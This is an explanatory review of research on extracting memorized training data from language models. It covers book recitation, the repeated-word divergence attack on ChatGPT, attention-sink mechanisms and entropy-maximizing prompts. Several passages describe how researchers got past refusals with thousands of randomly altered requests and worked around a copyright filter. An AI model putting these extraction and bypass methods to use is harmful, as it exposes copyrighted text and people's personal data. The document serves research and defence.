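Books make a good test because a researcher can compare the output with a complete original. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) moved a 100-token window through each of 200 books, 10 characters at a time. For each window, they calculated the probability that a model would produce the second half after the first, and they counted the passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. Most of the 14 base models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. It reproduced nearly the whole Harry Potter book when given only the first few words.

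In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chat models in August and September 2025 on 13 books, most of which Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized well. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the original text. If the reply contained most of the book's next few words, they kept asking the model to go on, without giving it any more of the book. A run ended when the model refused to continue or signaled the end of the book, or when the budget ran out.

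Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated method that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds. It altered only the instruction, not the words of the book.

To score the output, they looked for runs of words that matched the book in the right order, joined runs separated by tiny gaps, and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The recovered share is the number of remaining matching words divided by the length of the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

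| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words before refusing to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers tried each chapter separately and retried after refusals, it sometimes complied with a request it had previously refused. The 4% therefore measures how reliably it refused more than how much it had memorized. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced over 94% of three other books: *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

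The table can't be used to rank the models, because it shows each model's best run and the settings differed between models. Most of the other combinations of book and model gave 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books likely to work. Gemini complied, but a filter against reciting copyrighted text at first cut off its output, so the researchers adjusted their settings and their request to avoid this.

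As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models got past the opening. A single unmatched book is a weak control by the standard that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later set, but matching passages of hundreds or thousands of words are very unlikely to be coincidence. The scoring also excludes imitation. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones* in its own wording and scored zero for that book.

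It is less clear why the altered requests worked. The coverage hypothesis would suggest that they worked because random changes to spelling and word order make an instruction less like anything in the safety training. But sending thousands of requests also gives a model thousands of chances to comply, and GPT-4.1 refused inconsistently even when the wording was identical. Sending the unaltered request equally often would separate the two explanations. Either way, the alterations only got the model past its refusal, and the text it then continued was the familiar opening of a famous book.

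Even when models reproduce long stretches of a book, they may have stored more of it than they reproduce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the newer book. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At a thousand attempts per second, the least probable memorized passages would take several times the age of the universe to produce. The researchers therefore want to reserve "extractable memorization" for text that both passes the comparison with newer books and comes out within a realistic number of attempts.

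This result also affects the hidden-behavior hypothesis. Llama 3.1 70B was tested here as a base model, so post-training could not have hidden anything, yet most of the text it had memorized was impractical to extract. If a chat model recites less than it has memorized, that alone therefore doesn't show that post-training conceals the rest.

### Text before the prompt

In everyday use, a passage usually reaches a model with other text, such as a user's instructions or documents from a search tool. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such additions prevent recitation. For about 49,000 web passages, they calculated the probability that each of three small post-trained models would continue the passage's prefix correctly for 32 tokens. They presented the prefix alone, after a related document or after an unrelated one, and did not use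 the chat template. The table shows how many passages Llama 3 8B Instruct would complete with a probability above roughly one in nine million.

| Length of prefix | Nothing added | Related document | Unrelated document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 106 |
| 64 tokens | 384 | 387 | 384 |
| 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 665 |

Added text reduced extraction a little when the prefix was short and barely changed the totals when it was long. Mostly the same passages were extractable with and without it. At 128 tokens, of the passages that passed the threshold either with nothing added or with a related document added, 91% passed both ways. Most of the passages that changed status were close to the threshold. Some dropped below it, and a smaller number became extractable only when a document came first.

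The latter group shows why a control matters, since the threshold is lenient and the suffixes are shorter than 50 tokens. One published example is a forum post that repeats itself, so the prefix already contained every word of the suffix. The added document may have made the model more likely to copy from the prompt, which does not require memorization. Another example, the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", is much more convincing.

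The chat template had a far larger effect than any document. When the researchers put the prefix in a user's message and scored the suffix as the assistant's reply, measured memorization fell sharply in all three models and at every prefix length. In the original training text, the suffix directly followed the prefix, with no chat markers between them. These markers are very common in post-training data, but this combination of markers and web text is not. So an unfamiliar arrangement can suppress recitation, at least when it interrupts the original passage.

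### What the chat template brings out

The same template can also draw out data from post-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, reasoned that a model should associate the template with this data because developers introduce the template at that stage. They gave OLMo 2 13B only the token that starts a document and the marker that opens the user's turn, then let it write the rest. The model wrote a user's question and usually an answer to it.

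They repeated this a million times and searched the model's 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output. They compared embeddings of whole texts, which are close together when the meanings are similar, rather than comparing wording. One output was an algebra problem that also appeared in the training data, with the same question and solution but different wrong answer choices. It scored 0.99 for meaning, where 1 is the maximum, and 0.70 for wording. Almost none of the outputs reached the 0.9 for wording that a common standard requires. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such standards miss at least nine tenths of the post-training data that a model reproduces.

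The evidence that the template itself makes the difference is weaker. Across 1,000 outputs from each prompt, the average similarity to the closest training example was 0.892 with the user's marker and 0.857 with the start token alone. It is also hard to tell how much of the similarity reflects memorization without similar examples from outside the training data, because a model that has learned to write school algebra problems will write some that resemble its training examples even without memorizing them.

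Some results are harder to explain that way. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems, reproduced several of its training questions word for word. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train a model to reproduce the questions. Even so, the probability of some questions rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before this training to 10⁻⁵ after it. The outputs were also a useful substitute for the original data. A smaller OLMo 2 model trained on about 930,000 of them did about as well in most tests as one trained on the real examples, though it was clearly worse at following precise instructions.

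Barbero and colleagues tested only open models, because providers of closed models add the chat template themselves and users can't send part of it alone. Still, the marker that opens a user's turn, which is among the most familiar tokens to a post-trained model, prompted the models to output text from the stage of training in which they had learned the marker.

### Consequences for the coverage hypothesis

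The coverage hypothesis can't be entirely right about recitation. If it were, familiar inputs would seldom cause recitation, but copying more of the training data into the prompt makes it more likely. These results better fit a simpler explanation, that a model tends to produce the text that followed similar input in training, and sometimes it has learned that text word for word.

Limiting the hypothesis to chat models would not make it fit all the evidence. ChatGPT recited little in response to everyday messages (0.02%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced most of a novel after plain requests and a familiar opening. Poor coverage may still be one of several ways to make a chat model recite. To show that, an experiment would have to find more recitation after a strange input than after a familiar one, in the same model, with the same amount of output and the same rule for matches.

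These experiments reveal much less about safety bypasses, because all the refusals in the book study were refusals to continue a book. Grok 3 refused partway through *1984*. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at the start, so they recited text only after a bypass. Better refusals would have helped prevent both the bypass and the recitation in those two models. Rewriting unusual input into common tokens might have restored some of their refusals, but it would not have stopped Gemini or Grok from reciting, because the opening of a well-known novel already consists of common tokens in a familiar order.

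## Testing what happens when a model repeats one word

ChatGPT recited training data in only 0.02% of its output when prompted with everyday snippets of text. When Nasr and colleagues asked it to repeat one word, the share rose to about 3%. That prompt contained only an instruction and a common word, so the model had no passage to continue. This result is the best-known case of a strange input triggering recitation, and it is much of why the coverage hypothesis is appealing.

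### The 2023 experiment

Nasr and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to developers, to repeat a word forever. It typically wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to other text. They call a reply divergent if the model first does the repetitive task correctly, then abandons it and keeps writing. Much of the text after the switch was nonsense, but some passages of at least 50 tokens matched text in their web collection.

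Spending $200 on queries produced over 10,000 different memorized passages. Nasr and colleagues raised that count to 27,171 in their 2025 paper. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, ran to more than 4,000 characters. Over 93% of the passages appeared only once, so the model wasn't just repeating a few famous texts. The output included complete poems, the abstract of a scientific article, copyright notices and an exact Bitcoin address. Random strings like that address are good evidence of memorization, because a model can't produce them just by writing plausible text. Some replies joined two memorized texts, such as two software licenses.

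The team also searched 15,000 replies for personal data, including phone numbers, street and email addresses, names and birthdays. They checked what they found against their web text to separate real details from invented ones. Memorized personal data appeared in 16.9% of the replies tested. The 2025 paper gives a lower figure, 9.5% of 15,309 divergent replies, but it counts only phone numbers and email addresses and uses a different detection tool.

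The best-known result is that the repeated word made the model emit training data 150 times as often as normal, but that multiple depends on a very small baseline. For the 2025 paper, the team collected another 1,000 replies to snippets of Wikipedia and found that 0.08% of gpt-3.5-turbo's tokens belonged to memorized passages. With that baseline, the multiple is a little under 40. In the same run, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the related model without the chat format, was 2.5%, compared with 0.85% in the earlier and much larger run. The repeated word therefore raised the chat model's rate to between one and four times that of the less restricted Instruct model. Most of the increase came from undoing whatever kept the chat model's rate so low, as the hidden-behavior hypothesis predicts.

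The experiment measured only one of the two failures. Automated screening rated 133 of the replies as probably toxic, but these don't count as safety bypasses because the request was harmless.

### Why the number of tokens matters

The words that made the model diverge were ordinary ones, and each was a single token in its vocabulary. Nasr and colleagues never saw divergence with words of two or more tokens. Instead, the model either kept repeating the word or replied that doing so would not be productive.

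The researchers could measure this more finely in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct because OpenAI's interface showed its token probabilities. For each of 40 words, they tracked the chance that the model would write the word once more after a given number of repeats. For single-token words, this chance fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99% after several thousand repeats.

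The rarity of the input alone does not easily explain this difference. A page that repeats a two-token word a thousand times is surely about as unusual as one that repeats a one-token word, so if rarity caused the failure, both should cause it. The failure also can't be due to poorly learned tokens, as it was with "SolidGoldMagikarp", because these were common words that the model used correctly in other contexts.

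A defender of the coverage hypothesis could reply that rarity should be measured in sequences of tokens. Tokenizers merge frequent runs, such as rows of dashes, into single tokens, so long runs of the same token may be rarer in training data than they appear to be from the text. This could be tested by counting such runs in an open model's training data and comparing them with runs of two-token words. The difference would have to be very large to explain a drop to below 0.1% in one case and no visible drop in the other.

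Among single-token words, the most productive yielded over 100 times as much memorized text as the least productive. Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less memorized text even when it did diverge. Divergence and recitation may therefore have partly separate causes, and the later evidence from other models also suggests this.

### A resemblance to the start of a document

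Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long repetition might affect a chat model much like the marker that separates documents in its training data. During pretraining, developers save computing time by joining many documents into one long sequence, with a special marker between them. The text before a marker is unrelated to the text after it, so the model learns to ignore the earlier text. If OpenAI did not block users from inserting this marker, they might be able to use it to make a chat model ignore the conversation and start writing a new document.

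Researchers looked for signs that repeating a token leads LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, to behave as if a new document were starting. At each position, a model computes a vector called a query, which determines which parts of the preceding text it draws on. The researchers compared the last-layer queries of a repeated token with the query of LLaMA's start-of-document marker. The two rapidly became more alike as the repetitions went on, which did not happen in naturally generated text. They inferred that after many repeats the model predicts roughly what it would predict at the start of a document.

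If this explanation is right, the unusual input works by putting the model into a state that was very common in training, the start of a document. Generating text from an empty prompt was also one of the methods that extracted memorized text from GPT-2. The model would then recite text because its training covered document openings well, and the unusual prompt would only be a way to reach that state from inside a chat.

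The replies suggest that the model doesn't reset completely, though, because the repeated word still influences the output. Prompts that repeated a word connected with literature produced paragraphs from novels and whole poems, and sexual words were more likely to produce explicit text. The replies resemble documents that open with the repeated word, and later theoretical work offers a possible explanation.

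### From the first token to the repeated word

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to particular neurons. Their explanation starts with attention. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which let a token draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. A head gives each available position *j* a weight α*ⱼ*, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average Σ α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ*, where the value v*ⱼ* is a vector computed from the token at position *j*.

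In most models, the first token gets far more attention than its content warrants, which makes it an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two views of its purpose. A head may use it as an empty slot when no token deserves attention, since the weight has to go somewhere, or the model may park information there to collect later. On either view the model has to know which token is first. Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 works this out indirectly, and that the method breaks down under repetition:

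1. The heads in the first layer prefer to attend to tokens different from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so all its attention falls on itself. This gives it a distinctive output, which marks it for the rest of the model.
2. In the next layer, two neurons respond to the mark and add very large values to the first token's internal state. The team calls these sink neurons.
3. In later layers, the large values draw attention from the rest of the text, and the first token becomes a sink.
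4. In a long run of one word, nearly every token that a copy can attend to is identical to it. Averaging identical values gives the same value back, so the copy's output is almost what it would be if the copy stood alone. It receives the mark, the sink neurons respond, and later layers treat it as another first token.

To check that the neurons were responsible, Yona and colleagues set the neurons' output to zero while Llama 2 read 1,200 copies of a token. The abnormally large values shrank in both the first token and the repeated ones. The team also found one or two sink neurons in an early layer of LLaMA 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. The number of repeats needed to create a sink ranged from 450 in LLaMA 1 7B to 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

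The exact first-layer behavior appeared only in Llama 2, and even there, some words did not form sinks after many repeats. It is also unclear how well this explanation applies to ChatGPT, whose weights are secret. ChatGPT often diverged after fewer than 200 repeats, while all four of these models needed many more to form a sink. ChatGPT may have been more sensitive, or something else may have contributed to its divergence.

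### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues also proved that repetition must eventually disrupt any model of this general design. When a prompt starts with a fixed number of other tokens and then repeats one token *n* times, the model's internal representation of the last copy gets closer, as *n* grows, to the one it would have if that token were the entire input.

The proof begins with a single layer. Suppose *k* tokens precede the repetition, and let v be the value of the repeated token. The attention head's output at the last copy is the sum of α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ* over the *k* earlier tokens, plus the remaining weight times v. If the token stood alone, the output would be v. The two outputs therefore differ by the sum of α*ⱼ*(v*ⱼ* − v) over the earlier tokens. Attention scores in a given model are bounded, so no weight exceeds *C*/*n* for some constant *C*, where *n* is the sequence length.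 If no value vector is longer than *r*, the difference is at most 2*rkC*/*n*, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. The rest of the layer can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, so the argument can be repeated layer by layer.

If an attention head spread its weight equally over all tokens, a 20-token introduction would get half of its attention when followed by 20 copies of a word, but only 2% when followed by 980. The instruction at the start of the prompt would then have little influence, and the prompt would look to the model like a text consisting of one word. This explanation differs slightly from the earlier idea that the model returns to a blank document, and it fits the finding that the repeated word influences the output.

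The theorem doesn't establish how many repeats a real model needs, because the constants could be large. Yona and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 with a short introduction followed by up to 500 copies of a word, using several different words. The first layer's output approached its output for the lone token well within the length of text the model can read.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, provide independent support from experiments on five open base models that tested what makes the first position special. Changing the first token's positional signal made little difference. But when they forced an ordinary token, the sixteenth in a passage, to attend only to itself, the share of attention heads that used this position as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama 3.2 3B. The share rose in all five models, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B.

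Finally, they gave the models 64 copies of a randomly chosen token, with no start marker or introduction. In Llama 3.2 3B, abnormally large internal values appeared at every position. When they put one different token near the beginning, the large values disappeared from the positions after it. The pattern was consistent in three of the five models, but in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B it was weaker and depended on the chosen tokens. These runs could be short because no other text came before them. In a real prompt, by the theorem's logic, the run has to be long enough to outweigh everything before it.

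### What this means for rarity

The mechanism could explain why only single-token words worked. When a model repeats a two-token word, each token can also attend to many copies of the other token. The average then mixes two values, so the output no longer resembles that of a single token on its own. The theorem also doesn't apply to such a sequence, however long it is.

But the protection may be incomplete. Yona and colleagues found that different heads in Llama 2's first layer handle different groups of tokens. Two different tokens from the same group could trigger the sink neurons without any exact repetition, so some multi-token words might also cause divergence if their tokens fall into one group. Looking for such words would be a useful test of the mechanism, since Nasr and colleagues found no multi-token word that caused divergence in ChatGPT.

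Rarity explains little of the divergence. A property of averaging triggers it, and this can happen even with the most common word in the language. Training also covers long repetitions of a two-token word poorly, yet the model handles them well, so poor coverage alone is not enough to cause divergence.

The rarity of long repetitions in training data may still be part of the cause in a looser sense. Models learn to treat a token as the first one if attention picks up only that same token. This works because ordinary documents rarely contain hundreds of identical tokens in a row. With enough long repetitions in its training data, a model might learn a more reliable way to recognize the first token. Training two otherwise identical models, one with long repetitions in its data and one without, would test this and show whether adding them is enough to prevent the failure.

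### A patch for the sink neurons

Because the problem depends on one or two neurons, Yona and colleagues could try to correct it directly. Their patch takes the sink neuron's activity at the second token of the prompt, where it is normally low, and copies that value to every later position, including those of tokens the model generates. The first token keeps its own value and can still act as a sink, but no later token can become one through that neuron.

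They tested the patched models on five standard benchmarks. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | LLaMA 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
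| ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, which seems fair for Llama 2. But all five of Mistral's scores fell by between half a point and just over one point. That looks more like a small real decline than noise, although they don't give error margins.

There is less evidence that the patch works. Most of it is example replies from LLaMA 1, in which the unpatched model drifts into other text. There is no count of how often the patch prevents divergence or of how much memorized text it stops the model from revealing. The benchmarks contain no harmful requests, so they don't test whether the patch changes how well the models refuse them. Yona and colleagues say the patch doesn't fully remove the weakness, because the theorem applies to the whole design and not just to these neurons.

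The patch is more useful for research than its test results suggest. It doesn't change the input, the training data or the weights that store memorized passages, so if it stopped a model from reciting training data after repeated words, the recitation would have to depend on the sink circuit. That experiment needs an open model that readily recites in this way, which has been hard to find.

### Divergence without training text

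Yona and colleagues explain how a model stops repeating the word but not why it then outputs memorized text, a gap they list among the limitations of their work. Attention sinks could in principle lead to any kind of text, and in most models they lead to text that isn't memorized.

LLaMA 7B, the model in which Nasr and colleagues found the resemblance to the start of a document, diverges without emitting training data. For their 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 open models, all of which diverged. The rates differed widely even between models of similar size, such as OPT 1.3B (32%) and Pythia 1.4B (85%). But divergence almost never led to memorized text, with fewer than 0.05% of cases doing so for two Pythia models and fewer than 0.14% for LLaMA 65B.

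These models had memorized plenty of text. When prompted with random snippets of Wikipedia, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 65B recited training data in more than half a percent of their output. That figure counts tokens, while the repeated-word figure counts cases. A reply of many tokens counts as a case if it contains just one memorized passage, so the true gap is probably larger than it appears. For these base models, a strange prompt was much less effective at triggering recitation than familiar text.

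Yona and colleagues give an example of a leak from an open model. After 50 repeats of a short word, Pythia 12B wrote a paragraph about 3D printing that covers the same steps as a web page in its training data. The wording is different, and the team calls the output a rephrasing. It doesn't meet the usual standard for extraction, which is 50 matching tokens, and many web pages describe 3D printing in similar terms.

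ChatGPT may have behaved unusually because it had memorized more. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained it on the same data many times to get the most out of a model small enough to run cheaply. They tested whether repeated training increases memorization, using models trained for between 1 and 44 passes over their data, and found that models with more passes had memorized a larger share of it. This could explain why ChatGPT leaked so much training data when it leaked any. It doesn't explain why LLaMA 65B reproduced hardly any training data after repeated words, even though it did so nearly as readily as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct when prompted with ordinary snippets.

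Post-training may matter more. The 12 open models were base models or close to it, so they had no chat behavior for the repetition to remove. In ChatGPT, the repetition may have removed that behavior, so the model went back to writing ordinary web documents, some of them from memory. But base models already write web documents, and the open models apparently wrote worse text than usual after a long repetition. It is still unknown why ChatGPT produced fluent, memorized text and they did not. Repeating the experiment on an open model before and after its chat training would be a good way to find out.

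*Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that asking for repetition is an unreliable way to make models diverge. It instead uses a run of sharp rises in the entropy of the model's output as a better guide to when memorized text will follow. This approach also distinguishes a model that only loses the task from one that goes on to recite training data. The same prompt can lead to nonsense or to training data, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference.

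### Tests by developers and the position in 2026

Nasr and colleagues discovered the ChatGPT leak on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing. By the time of their 2025 paper, this particular attack no longer worked on ChatGPT, and it had never worked on GPT-4. They knew of no other commercial model that it affected until Google released Gemini.

The same paper reports that in a test of Gemini 1.5 Pro, 44% of 3,750 replies diverged. In those replies, 0.35% of the tokens came from memorized passages, which the team traced to 23 training documents. Google had already made the test part of its safety reporting. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report on its next models, credits the method to Google's 2024 report on Gemini and repeats the test with 3,750 prompts, divided evenly among 125 single-token characters.

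| Model | Replies that diverged | Memorized share of the text after divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | about 69% | about 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 models | about 59% | about 0.2% |

The 0.2% figure is a single rounded value for both newer generations. Most of what they recited was boilerplate code or web content. When a reply didn't diverge, the model had often refused to repeat the character or misunderstood the request, so a low divergence rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model can repeat reliably.

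From Gemini 1.5 to the later models, divergence became more common while recitation became rarer. This suggests that divergence alone is not enough to cause recitation, since the two would otherwise have risen together. Recitation probably fell because the newer models had memorized less training text. Google also measured discoverable extraction on passages from over 700,000 training documents, and the Gemini 2 models completed far fewer of them than earlier models had.

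These tests lack a comparison with ordinary prompts. Gemini's 0.2% rate after divergence could be well above its normal rate, as ChatGPT's was, or below it, as the open models' rates were. Google's figures for discoverable extraction can't serve as the comparison because they don't measure free writing. The developer tests therefore show that commercial models still diverged in 2025 and sometimes recited training data afterward, but not that the repeated character made recitation more likely.

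Since then, research has moved toward the sinks themselves. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) notes that most work on repetition concerns loops in a model's output, and much less concerns repetitive prompts. Developers have also begun to redesign attention, partly because the very large values behind sinks may make models harder to compress. Kiya and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as designs intended to reduce them. One approach, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, is a gate that lets an attention head output nothing, so unwanted attention no longer has to go to a sink. The Chinese model Kimi K3 combines such gates with layers that keep a running summary of fixed size. Of its 93 layers, 69 keep this summary and 24 attend to the whole text.

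A model without strong sinks should be less prone to the confusion that Yona and colleagues describe, but it could lose track of a long repetition in another way. The convergence theorem covers standard attention and doesn't directly apply to layers that keep a running summary. Google's test would be easy to run on these newer designs. With ordinary prompts added as a control, it would show whether the models still diverge and whether divergence makes them recite training data.

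## Comparing familiar, random and confusing prompts

Google's tests of repeated characters did not include ordinary prompts for comparison. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues made that comparison on open models, using repeated words, snippets of Wikipedia, random tokens and inputs chosen to maximize the model's uncertainty about the next token. This helps separate two properties of a strange prompt. Perplexity measures how unlike the training data the prompt is, and entropy measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next.

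### Entropy and perplexity

If a model gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, that token's surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits. The perplexity of a text is 2ˢ, where *s* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *pᵢ* is the average surprisal of its *N* tokens. It expresses that average as a number of equally likely choices.

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the average is 2.25 bits and the perplexity is 2 to the power of 2.25, or about 4.8. The model predicted this text about as well as if it had chosen among 4.8 equally likely tokens each time.

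Entropy is the expected surprisal at a single position, calculated before the next token is known. The formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the whole vocabulary. If only four tokens could come next, with the same probabilities as above, the entropy would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If the model gives one token a probability of 1, the entropy is zero. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its entropy is at most 15 bits.

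Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model, so it can also be used to filter unusual prompts. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next words. After "The capital of France is", entropy is low, and if the next word is "turnip", the text's perplexity jumps. A document that repeats one word hundreds of times is rare, but both measures soon fall as the word repeats because the model assigns a high probability to another copy.

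### Five kinds of prompt on the same models

Ko and colleagues gave three base models 500 prompts of each kind. They searched large public collections of pretraining data for matches to the replies and counted those that met the usual 50-token standard. OLMo's training data is public, but Meta has not published Llama's, so the search may have missed some recitation by the two Llama models.

| Prompt | LLaMA 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
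|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat a word | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| End-of-text marker, repeated | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Twenty random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Input chosen to maximize uncertainty | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

On Llama 2, random tokens produced 54 successful replies and Wikipedia snippets produced 43, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The counts were 37 and 35 on one of the other models, and 6 and 7 on the other. Random tokens are far rarer in training data than Wikipedia snippets, so rarity by itself seems to add little. The results for repeated words support this, since those prompts are also unusual and produced at most one success per model.

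Inputs that maximized uncertainty were about twice as effective as random tokens on the Llama models and five times as effective on OLMo. These differences are too large to be due to chance. They are also hard to attribute to rarity, because almost no document contains either kind of string.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Five tokens is very little familiar text, and in the earlier tests on GPT-J, longer excerpts made recitation much more likely. The inputs also differed in length. The search for confusing inputs, which used the models' weights, may have changed more than the uncertainty. For example, it may have favored tokens that often come just before a new document. A stronger test would use the same kind of search to find inputs at several levels of entropy and check whether recitation rises with entropy.

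One variation comes close to such a test. The main search aimed for high entropy throughout the input, while the variant aimed for it only after the last token. The variant did worse on Llama 2 (18.4%) and OLMo (2.4%) but about the same on LLaMA 1 (16.4%). Ko and colleagues take this as evidence that the uncertainty has to last. However, their results for the variant contain an error. For Llama 2, they report fewer matches when allowing ten wrong tokens than when allowing five, which is impossible.

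### Much lower rates in chat models

The same prompts extracted little memorized data from post-trained models. To extract more, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the models on questions paired with answers to other questions, hoping to weaken the effects of post-training and confuse the models. They also tried an earlier method from Nasr and colleagues, which fine-tunes a chat model on ordinary pretraining text and then prompts it with Wikipedia snippets.

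| Prompt | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 3 Instruct 70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat a word | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Twenty random tokens | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Wikipedia snippet, after fine-tuning on pretraining text | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Input chosen to maximize uncertainty, after mismatched fine-tuning | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.8% |

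The paper's introduction gives higher figures for chat models, up to 18.8%, but these allow 10 of the 50 tokens to differ. Under such a loose rule, a filled-in template can count as memorized text. In one published match, the model wrote a software download page whose program name, date and file size differed from those on the page in the training data. The introduction's figures for base models count only exact matches, so they aren't comparable with the chat model figures.

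For Llama 2-Chat, the team also tested the inputs and the fine-tuning separately. Without fine-tuning, inputs that maximized uncertainty and random tokens both succeeded 1.2% of the time. After the mismatched fine-tuning, random tokens succeeded 2.4% of the time and the maximizing inputs 3.0%, a difference of three replies. The advantage of induced uncertainty therefore largely disappeared in this chat model, and most of the gain came from the fine-tuning. This fits the hidden-behavior hypothesis better than the coverage hypothesis.

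Random tokens did lead to more successes than Wikipedia snippets across the three chat models before any fine-tuning, with 12 in 1,500 attempts compared with one. The counts are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. More recitation after a strange input than after a familiar one in the same model is the kind of evidence needed to support the coverage hypothesis.

The chat template complicates this result. Ko and colleagues entered their maximizing inputs as raw text, without the template, to measure the worst case. If they also entered the random tokens as raw text but used the template for the Wikipedia snippets, the template could account for the difference. Even if all the prompts were raw text, the result may not apply to commercial chatbots, because their users usually can't remove the template.

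### The rise in entropy before recitation

Ko and colleagues chose to maximize uncertainty because they saw Llama 2 70B's uncertainty rise before it recited memorized text in reply to repeated-word prompts. The model stopped repeating the word in 78% of 500 replies, but usually wrote something meaningless. In a published example of recitation, its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose and stayed high for several tokens before it began Psalm 23. The success rate was only 0.2%, or one reply in 500, so the pattern needed support from other prompts.

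The researchers compared the average entropy over the five tokens before each memorized passage with the average over the first five tokens of replies that contained no such passage. With random-token prompts, entropy averaged 6.64 bits before memorized passages and 6.10 bits in the other replies, equivalent to choosing among about 100 and 69 equally likely tokens. With Wikipedia snippets after fine-tuning, the averages were 7.21 and 3.81 bits, or about 148 and 14 tokens.

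The first gap is small, and the comparison may not be entirely fair, because the two measurements come from different places in the text. If a model began reciting with the first word of its reply, the five tokens before the passage would belong to the random prompt, where high entropy is expected. Entropy also normally rises when a text changes subject, since the earlier text no longer helps predict the next word. The rise could therefore accompany the switch to a memorized passage without causing it. The experiment with maximizing inputs is better evidence of a cause, because it changed the uncertainty and then measured recitation.

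The team calls sustained high entropy necessary but not sufficient for this kind of extraction. It is clearly not sufficient, since even the entropy-maximizing inputs failed to produce a match in 78% of attempts on Llama 2. Brief spikes in entropy can have no lasting effect. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes bursts of seemingly random tokens in a model's written reasoning, including a stray Tibetan token in an otherwise coherent passage. Entropy rises at these points, but the stray tokens mostly don't affect the reasoning that follows.

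The claim that high entropy is necessary can hold only for prompts that contain no memorized text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely defines memorization as placing unusually high probability on specific sequences from the training data. A model with a 50% chance of completing a 50-token passage averages only 0.02 bits of surprisal per token. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of a Harry Potter book from its first few words, which would not have been a confusing prompt. Ko and colleagues do limit their claim to untargeted extraction, in which the attacker isn't looking for a particular passage.

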